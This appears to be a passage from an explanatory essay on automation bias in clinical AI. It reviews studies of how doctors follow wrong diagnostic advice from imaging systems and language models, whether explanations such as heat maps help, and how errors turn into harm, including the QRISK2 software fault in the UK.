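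The second figure is more informative because it counts only correct answers that a radiologist gave up. The first may include mistakes that the radiologists would have made anyway, since it is easy to be off by one category. If some of the 180 first answers were already wrong, the radiologists gave up more than a third of the correct ones. The study also tested whether heat maps reduce these errors.

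### When a real system misses a cancer

Planted errors may fall on images that a real system would have read correctly. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) instead used a commercial AI system's own mistakes. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with the AI. The set deliberately included 14 mammograms in which the AI missed cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

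On the 14 cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone, and five or six with the AI. This is an error of omission, and a reader is unlikely to spot it by examining the AI's output because there is no mark to examine.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women when reading alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The AI had placed three marks on it, with a highest score of 35 out of 100. The researchers counted this as a false alarm, but a reader might well have found the low score reassuring.

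Both results could also have occurred because the readers were less willing to recall women in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whether or not they trusted the AI. The design can't rule this out because the AI round always came second.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Pesapane writes that "the visual search itself contracted", which is a strong conclusion to draw from so small a change. The fall in sensitivity is stronger evidence, although it comes from ten people and 14 images.

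### Planted errors in a language model's advice

Qazi and colleagues tested written advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources, or both.

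The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged and the other half to receive them with deliberate errors inserted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

| | Unchanged advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Difference after adjustment |
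|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the scores cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If both groups scored the same on the other three, the difference in reasoning score on the flawed cases would be about 28 points. In addition, NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors could not have misled the rest.

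But as with the mammograms, the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two. If physicians working alone would have scored 78%, the unchanged advice added about 7 points to the raw score and the flawed advice took away about 5. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice didn't help or harm them on average.

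The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. But the physicians were still susceptible to wrong automated diagnoses after 20 hours of training, some of it on exactly this problem. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, enrolled 72 AI-trained physicians to test a prompt urging them to be more careful.

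### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. If so, the trial may have measured how doctors respond to bad information in general rather than automation bias. Qazi and colleagues had no group that received the same errors from a human, so their results can't show which of the two they measured.

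In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse, whichever label it carried.

This supports the objection and also suggests that scepticism about AI offers little protection against wrong advice. The radiologists in the study rated advice as lower in quality when it seemed to come from an AI, yet the harm from inaccurate advice did not depend on the label. Physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays rated both sources alike. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a related experiment, using only correct advice, in which physicians rated advice labelled as AI more highly than advice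 labelled as human. Doctors' opinions of AI seem to vary between studies and may be only weakly related to how they use its advice.

However, Gaube and colleagues changed only the label on the advice. Its wording and mistakes were typical of a human expert, so the experiment doesn't show how doctors respond to the long, fluent text of a language model. Failing to find a difference between the two labels also doesn't show that there is none.

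The objection matters most for deciding whether software makes care worse than it is now. Doctors already take advice from colleagues who are sometimes wrong, and a fair comparison would include those errors. But a program can be used for every patient, not only those a doctor would ask a colleague about, and a fault in it can recur in every hospital that uses it. Doctors who are as likely to follow wrong advice from software as from colleagues could still make more mistakes because they get advice from software more often.

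### Anchoring among pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues' experiment shows how much a published rate depends on the method of counting. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while seeing a real AI system's estimates. Genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA, so an overestimate can lead a laboratory to run a test that misses a mutation. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one sequencing method requires.

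The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they worked against a countdown. Yet in 67 of the 560 assisted readings, an expert moved to the AI's side of the 25% threshold, and these changes corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right answers wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in the older review. But the 560 readings include all those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the 7% doesn't measure how often experts followed wrong advice. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the expert initially right in 150 readings, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 25% of them.

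The count of negative consultations also leaves out false confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a doctor's initial wrong answer, because the answer doesn't change. The doctor may still become surer of the mistake and stop looking for another answer. In the new study, the experts' average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI, and they relied on it more in the readings where they felt more confident. The same group examined confirmation bias in an earlier paper.

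The main purpose of the study was to measure anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown. The researchers fitted this model:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Ignoring the constant, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%, which crosses the threshold even though the expert has moved less than halfway towards the AI's estimate. People who receive advice from others typically move about 30% of the way towards it, while general practitioners in a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment moved about 54%.

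The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The expert and the AI judged the same image, so the AI's estimate contains information about the true percentage. Even without seeing that estimate, an expert who repeated the task would, on average, give a second answer somewhat closer to it than their noisy first guess would predict, and the model would count this as anchoring. Some of the 38 spoiled answers may also have been ordinary variation between two attempts at a hard visual estimate. The experiment had no group that did the task twice without AI, which would have shown how much answers change on their own.

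### When good advice goes unused

Doctors often improve when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, diagnostic accuracy was highest when the advice came with a mark on the image and was labelled as coming from AI, and doctors who were not radiologists benefited most. Real systems are sometimes wrong, but they can still improve performance overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, average AUC on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, was higher with AI support than without. Pesapane also mentions a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

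Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no clear benefit from giving doctors a language model, although people sometimes cite their trial as evidence that such models help. They randomly gave 25 of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4, a leading model at the time, on top of the usual resources such as Google and medical reference sites. All 50 had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is compatible with anything from a small harm to a useful gain.

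When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, it reached a median score of 92%, and its adjusted score was 16 points above that of the physicians without it. Yet the physicians who had access to GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it.

The physicians may have rejected the model's correct suggestions, or never obtained them. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and gave the model each case in full, while the physicians chose what to type in, and 16 of the 25 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. The 16-point advantage is uncertain (the interval runs from 2 to 30) because it is based on three attempts at six cases. It also comes from cases in which someone had already examined the patient and written down the relevant findings.

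The Swedish screening trial ScreenTrustCAD found what looks like the same reluctance in real care. It added an AI system as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. When only one of the three readers flagged a woman, radiologists recalled her 4.6% of the time if that reader was the AI and 14.2% of the time if it was a radiologist, according to the trade site DOTmed. DOTmed adds that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. If that was also true of the women only the AI had flagged, the warnings that radiologists dismissed more often were the more accurate ones.

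### Why the share of wrong advice matters

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than it would be in a usable product. In both studies with planted mammography errors, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the AI was wrong on 28 of Taib and colleagues' 60 images (47%). Half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group contained errors. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but this means a hospital can learn very little from the average accuracy in such an experiment.

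A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that doctors diagnose 75% of patients correctly on their own, 90% when a program gives them the right advice, and 40% when it gives them wrong advice. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong:

accuracy with advice = (1 − e) × 90% + e × 40%

| Illustrative figures for 1,000 patients | Program wrong in 5% of cases | Program wrong in 50% of cases |
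|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after right advice | 855 of 950 | 450 of 500 |
| Correct diagnoses after wrong advice | 20 of 50 | 200 of 500 |
| **Correct diagnoses in total** | **875 (87.5%)** | **650 (65%)** |
| Correct diagnoses without the program | 750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |

The doctors are equally easy to mislead in both columns, but they gain 12.5 percentage points with the better program and lose 10 with the worse one. Under these assumptions, gains and losses cancel out when 30% of the advice is wrong, so an experiment with that error rate would find no effect on average.

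For the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 77% if 5% of suggestions are wrong and about 50% if half are. The study did not measure these radiologists' accuracy without suggestions, so whether 77% would be an improvement is unknown.

The program can harm some patients even when it raises average accuracy. In the first column, 50 patients get wrong advice from the program. Doctors working alone would have diagnosed about 38 of them correctly, assuming that these patients were no harder to diagnose than the rest. With the program, doctors diagnose 20 correctly. The program therefore causes about 18 wrong diagnoses, while about 143 other patients get a right diagnosis because of it. Most hospitals would accept that exchange if the errors were equally serious, but missing a cancer is more serious than ordering an unnecessary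 scan.

In this example, the doctors also misdiagnose more patients by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice. They still misdiagnose 125 patients with the better program, and its advice was right for 95 of them. If the doctors accepted all of the program's advice, they would be right 95% of the time but would catch none of its errors.

The calculation assumes that doctors respond to wrong advice the same way however common it is, which is unlikely. Doctors who use a program that is wrong half the time will probably notice and start to ignore it. Doctors who use one that is wrong in 5% of cases may check it less and less. If they caught only 10% of its errors instead of 40%, their overall accuracy would fall only from 87.5% to 86%, but 45 of the 50 patients for whom the program was wrong would get a wrong diagnosis. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could easily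 miss the change.

### Experience, time pressure and difficulty

Experience helps doctors reject some kinds of wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on scans where an AI had sometimes marked a harmless variation. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without the AI, but only 7 when they could see its marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

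The other studies mostly found that less experienced clinicians relied more on automated advice. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, the least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong recommendations they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each group had two people and 60 decisions in total, so the difference is seven decisions. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI also declined with years in practice.

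But the readers in Taib and colleagues' study were highly experienced too, and they missed many of the cancers the AI had missed. The kind of error may explain the difference. An expert can look at a false mark on an artery and recognise a harmless variation. When the AI marks nothing, the expert has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no AI. Experience may not help with that, particularly if the AI is usually right when it marks nothing and doctors seldom learn which patients they wrongly cleared.

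In Povyakalo and colleagues' study, the best readers lost the most from CAD, although they were presumably the most able to tell when it was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced doctors who rely less on AI may also ignore it when it is right.

The evidence on time pressure is thin. Half of the pathologists' readings had a ten-second countdown, and 19 of 280 answers were spoiled both with and without it. The errors in those spoiled readings averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without, but they varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The experts moved slightly further towards the AI's estimates when hurried. Outside medicine, some experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure in a busy clinic, which comes from the number of patients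 waiting. Doctors can follow wrong advice without being rushed, as Qazi and colleagues' physicians did with over 12 minutes per case.

None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the cases while keeping the advice the same. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people rely more on automation when its output is hard to verify. That would fit their own task, which involved thousands of cells, too many to count by eye.

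Patients who are hard for software to diagnose tend to be hard for doctors too. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers working alone wrongly recalled 79% of the healthy women for whom the AI had raised a false alarm. Researchers who plant errors will put some in easy cases, where a doctor has a good chance of noticing them. A real system's errors are more likely to involve patients the doctor would also find hard to diagnose, so clinicians may catch a smaller share of them than these experiments suggest.

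## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Explanations can make doctors more accurate without helping them catch any of a diagnostic program's errors. If the program is usually right, anything that makes its advice more convincing will raise doctors' average accuracy, because they will follow it more often. To find out whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice, researchers have to include some wrong advice and analyze those cases separately.

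### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong place

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in an online trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each clinician received nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, usually from smoking) had caused the failure.

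The clinicians assessed the first two vignettes alone, with an accuracy of 73.0%. For the next six, they also saw an AI model's predictions. Three of these vignettes used an ordinary model, and three used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray areas behind each prediction. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

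The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so clinicians could see that bone density was poor evidence for it without knowing about AI. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought these heat maps were obvious and had expected participants to notice the problem.

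| Change from the 73.0% baseline | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have slightly reduced accuracy or restored more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models. But if most clinicians had noticed the fault and gone back to their own judgement, accuracy would have recovered by about 11 points, which is well outside the interval.

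Even the 2.3-point difference may not be due to clinicians spotting the bias. Heat maps were also associated with a 1.5-point gain when the model was sound, so they may have helped a little with every case, or the clinicians who saw them may have been slightly better at diagnosis to begin with.

Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to know how to read a heat map. A clinician who sees colour on a rib has to realise that the model used the bone as evidence, so its prediction has little to do with the lungs. Someone unfamiliar with heat maps might easily think that the map was badly drawn but the diagnosis was sound. Pneumonia is also common in people over 80, so the wrong diagnosis would often have looked plausible. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, too few to discover the pattern from the cases alone.

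The participants treat patients and don't specialize in reading X-rays. Radiologists might have objected more quickly to a highlighted bone, but the trial did not test this.

### One dermatology study, two accounts

Two universities' accounts of a newer experiment seem to disagree about how AI advice affects doctors. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that incorrect AI advice did not mislead clinicians, who did best with the prediction alone. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, particularly if a language model explained it.

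Both articles describe the same paper, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* by Xu, Hu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Their 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, contains the figures needed to reconcile the two accounts.

The researchers ran two experiments. In one, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care doctors typed in their three most likely diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Each participant assessed 12 photographs. The AI was wrong about two of the lay people's photographs and two or three of the doctors'.

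Participants saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms:

- the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it, with no further explanation
- the same with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the same with similar photographs that had the predicted diagnosis
- the same with a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

An image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer and told it to explain the diagnosis. Its explanation was therefore an argument for the classifier's answer and contained no information about how the classifier had reached it. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half."

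### More persuasive in both directions

The lay people gained most from written explanations when the AI was right and lost most when it was wrong.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

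In this table, every kind of explanation that helped more when the advice was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Explanations would produce this pattern if they made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge its advice. The evidence is strongest for written explanations, whose extra harm over the prediction alone was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.035).

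Written explanations still had the best average result, because the AI was right on ten of the 12 photographs. They raised lay people's accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. On these figures, they would remain the better choice on average until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. A developer who tested only average accuracy would therefore choose written explanations, even though they made the AI's errors hardest for people to catch.

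### Were the doctors really harder to mislead?

The doctors' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient because they checked the AI against their own knowledge. The result is weak evidence of resilience, because the doctors' first diagnosis without AI was right only 11.5% of the time and wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate.

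Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the doctor's first guess is eczema and the AI wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. A doctor who switches to pityriasis rosea has followed wrong advice, but accuracy stays the same because the first guess was also wrong. Lay people chose between two options and were right about 70% of the time on their own, so following wrong advice would clearly lower their accuracy.

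The researchers also had 320 medical students do the doctors' task, and the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, because both groups diagnosed the same kinds of photographs. But it shows only that doctors were harder to mislead than students.

MIT's other claim, that doctors did best with the prediction alone, is also uncertain. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with written explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of written explanations, so the difference could be due to chance.

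With written explanations, the doctors' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This may be one benefit of explanations even when they don't reveal the correct diagnosis, because a doctor who is unsure for good reason may order a test or ask a specialist.

### Does it matter whether the AI goes first?

According to Columbia's account, participants in half of the experimental conditions made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion. In the other half, they saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden. The doctors' final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

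The difference Columbia reports is in the share of "deferential" participants, whom Xu and colleagues define as those who misdiagnosed every photograph that the AI got wrong. Among doctors with written explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI gave its answer first.

This result has two problems. The 153 doctors were split among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 doctors each, so 19 percentage points is three or four people. The definition of deferential also includes many doctors who did not defer. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a 74% chance of getting every one of those two or three photographs wrong, and would then count as deferential.

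The two accounts are compatible because MIT's is about accuracy after wrong advice and Columbia's is about how many doctors met this definition. Neither gives much evidence about how often the doctors followed wrong advice. Seeing an AI's answer first plausibly makes doctors more likely to adopt it, but this experiment provides only weak support for that among doctors.

### Where intensive-care doctors looked

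In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested advice that doctors were better able to judge. They placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, choosing doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians then saw an AI recommendation and could change their doses.

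The researchers invented all of the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with doses that were far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the blood-pressure drug for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves, which could have worsened the heart problem.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but this includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The higher figure overstates how well they spotted unsafe advice, because they had asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. It also can't be compared with the 29%, which excludes requests for help.

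In 13 of the 76 unsafe cases, the physician would not have stopped the recommendation. In about six of these, the physician did not ask for a second opinion either. The nurse also made three scripted attempts to change each physician's decision on one of the unsafe recommendations. These attempts persuaded two of the 38 physicians, both junior, to accept it.

The screen showed four explanations next to each recommendation: how much better the AI rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, how the dose would change the predicted risk of death, the five most influential inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the physicians looked, but the eye-tracking glasses worked for only 19 of the 38.

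These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Average fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that the group was too small to detect a real difference. These results therefore don't show that the physicians ignored the explanations.

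The physicians also did not look back at the chart, monitor or patient more often after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues think this shows that the physicians did not try to find out why the AI was wrong. But the physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A physician who has decided on a small dose can reject a huge one without rereading the chart or knowing how the AI works.

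The experiment can't show whether the explanations prevented any errors, because every physician saw all four explanations and nobody received the recommendation alone. Physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations in general at an average of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of individual explanations were unrelated to how much they looked at them. A hospital that asks doctors whether they like a system's explanations will therefore learn little about whether doctors use them.

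### A more promising kind of explanation

An explanation may be more useful if it is part of the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looks for the visible characteristics dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. Fourteen dermatologists supplied labels and explanations for the 3,611 training images. If the system detects at least two characteristics, it diagnoses melanoma, names those characteristics and outlines where it found each one.

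Suppose the system reports an irregular border and an unusual patch of colour, and the dermatologist sees that the patch is only a reflection from the camera. The remaining characteristic is not enough for a diagnosis of melanoma under the system's rule, so the dermatologist knows that the error changes the answer. With an ordinary heat map, it would be much harder to tell whether the diagnosis still held without the reflection.

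Chanda and colleagues tested the system with 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images unaided, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its explanations as well. The explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, but Xu and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant gain in accuracy over the AI without explanations.

In a 2025 eye-tracking study of a dermatologist-like system, dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) was 2.8 percentage points higher with the system's explanations than with a standard AI, a statistically significant difference. They also looked more closely at images on which they disagreed with the system.

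This is the clearest evidence so far that explanations can make specialists more accurate. However, the 2.8 points combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The lay people in the other dermatology study also did better on average with written explanations, even though these made the AI's errors more harmful.

### When can an explanation expose an error?

An explanation can expose an error only if it is faithful, includes the step that went wrong, and gives the clinician something to compare with what they know.

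GPT-4V's explanations in the dermatology study were not faithful, because GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations. A statement about a mole's shape could be true even if the shape had not affected the diagnosis. A dermatologist who found that such a statement was false would have caught a mistake by GPT-4V but would not know whether the classifier was wrong. The explanations in the intensive-care simulation had a similar problem, because the simulation used no real AI.

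A faithful explanation can still leave out the cause of a mistake, because it can't include a fact that the program has no input for. It can also make a wrong input look unimportant, as the attributions for the Wells score did with the missing surgery.

The clinician also needs a way to check the step. A doctor can repeat a lactate test, but a claim that one dose would lower the risk of death by 3 percentage points is much harder to check at the bedside because the doctor has no independent figure to compare it with.

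General medical statements are a poor basis for checking a diagnosis, even when they are true. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), physicians rated the reasoning of language models that can process images. They gave two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, high marks for factual accuracy whether or not the diagnosis was right. Correct and incorrect answers differed most in specificity, meaning how precisely the reasoning described the visible features. A doctor can check a claim such as "scaling on the left elbow" by looking, but will find nothing wrong with the statement that eczema causes itchy, inflamed skin, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

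Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps nearly met all of these conditions, yet they made little measurable difference. They came from the biased model, marked the irrelevant area, and required clinicians to know only that pneumonia affects the lungs. But they showed only a location, so clinicians had to work out what the model had found there and what it meant for the diagnosis. The melanoma system's explanations give its findings in terms that dermatologists already use, which probably makes a mistake easier to recognise.

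Even a clinician who finds the error learns only not to rely on the program. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians who rejected every biased prediction would still have been right only about 73% of the time, because the heat map showed that the program's evidence was bad but not what was wrong with the patient.

A list of inputs with their sources might help the doctor find the correct answer as well as the error, but none of these trials tested such a list. In a simple experiment, doctors would interview an actor playing a patient whose record omits a past operation. Half of the doctors would see where each input came from, and researchers would count how many in each group asked about surgery.

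## How does a wrong automated diagnosis lead to harmful treatment?

A program's mistake harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does. If a program reports a 60% risk of a blood clot and the true risk is 80%, the doctor will probably treat the patient either way. A mistake is dangerous when the doctor would treat the patient at the reported risk but not at the true risk, or the reverse.

### The treatment threshold

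Doctors often have to treat a disease before they are sure the patient has it. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat because a streptococcal infection seems likely enough. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be to justify treatment, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains the reasoning.

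Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. On average, treatment then does this much good:

expected benefit of treating = p × B − (1 − p) × H

The result is positive when *p* is above the treatment threshold, H / (H + B). B and H can be in any unit, such as months of healthy life, as long as both use the same one. If an anticoagulant does four times as much good to a patient with a clot as harm to one without, then B = 4, H = 1 and the threshold is 20%.

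In the case where the program filled in an average for the patient's missing operation record, the screen showed a 15% risk of a clot when the true risk was 38%, so the doctor would withhold the drug. Among 100 such patients, about 38 would have a clot and would have gained a total of about 151 units from treatment, while the other 62 would have lost a total of 62 units. The error therefore leaves each patient about 0.89 units worse off on average.

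The program can also overestimate the risk. For example, if the record still lists an operation that the surgeon cancelled, the program might report a risk of 38% when the true risk is 12%.

| | Risk shown | True risk | Doctor's decision | Expected benefit of treating | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient had surgery, program fills in the average | 15% | 38% | Don't treat | +0.89 | 0.89 |
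| Surgery cancelled but still on record | 38% | 12% | Treat | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| Patient had no surgery, program fills in the average | 15% | 12% | Don't treat | −0.41 | None |

The program's error causes a loss only if it changes the decision, and the size of the loss then depends on how far the true risk is from the threshold. A patient with a true risk of 38% loses 0.89 whether the program reports 19% or 2%. A patient with a true risk of 21% loses only 0.05 if the program reports 19%.

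The same wrong probability can be harmless with one treatment and dangerous with another. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. With a treatment threshold of 5%, both 15% and 38% would lead to treatment, so the filled-in value would do no harm.

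This simple version assumes that no further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, replaced the single threshold with two. Below the lower one the doctor neither tests nor treats, between the two the doctor tests, and above the upper one the doctor treats without testing. A good test can protect a patient from a wrong estimate, since a scan would find the clot whatever the program's estimate. An underestimate is therefore most dangerous when it leads the doctor to decide that no test is needed.

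Doctors rarely do these calculations. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the model's thresholds often look implausibly different from those doctors seem to use. They also argue that the model needs changing when a drug is meant to prevent the event that defines the disease. The threshold is then the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and its side effects are as bad as a 2.5% chance of having one. The drug is worth taking if the risk of a heart attack is above 2.5% / 0.25 = 10%. For a patient who minds the side effects twice as much, the threshold is 20%.

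### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

GPs in the UK have used a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. In 2014, NICE lowered the risk threshold for offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, from 20% to 10%. The new threshold applied to people for whom changes to diet and exercise were not enough or not suitable.

In April 2016, the software company TPP found that the QRISK2 calculator in its record system, SystmOne, could give wrong scores, and that some of the faults dated back to 2009. About 2,600 practices used SystmOne. TPP blamed clinical codes missing from the tool and mistakes in translating between the coding systems used by QRISK2 and SystmOne (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). If a GP had recorded rheumatoid arthritis, which counts towards the score,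 under a code the calculator did not recognise, it would have scored the patient as not having the disease.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told practices in a letter that the formula itself was correct (the GP magazine Pulse published the text in *In full*). The fault affected scores when the calculator filled in its fields from the record, or when practices used it to search their records for patients at high risk. Automatic filling saved GPs time, but only those who cleared the fields and typed in the data by hand got an unaffected score. Neither a score of 8% nor one of 14% looks suspicious by itself, so to notice the error GPs would have had to compare the filled-in fields with what they knew of the patient.

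GP leaders quoted in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* said that pop-up messages about possible inaccuracy had appeared for some months before TPP disabled the calculator in May 2016. TPP disabled it on the instructions of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, and had a corrected version ready in June.

The first lists of patients to check went back only to October 2015. NHS England later told Pulse that as many as 260,000 patients might have had inaccurate scores, and TPP gave a range of 260,000 to 270,000. Both figures are close to 100 patients at each of 2,600 practices, so they are rough estimates of how many records needed checking, not of how many people got the wrong treatment.

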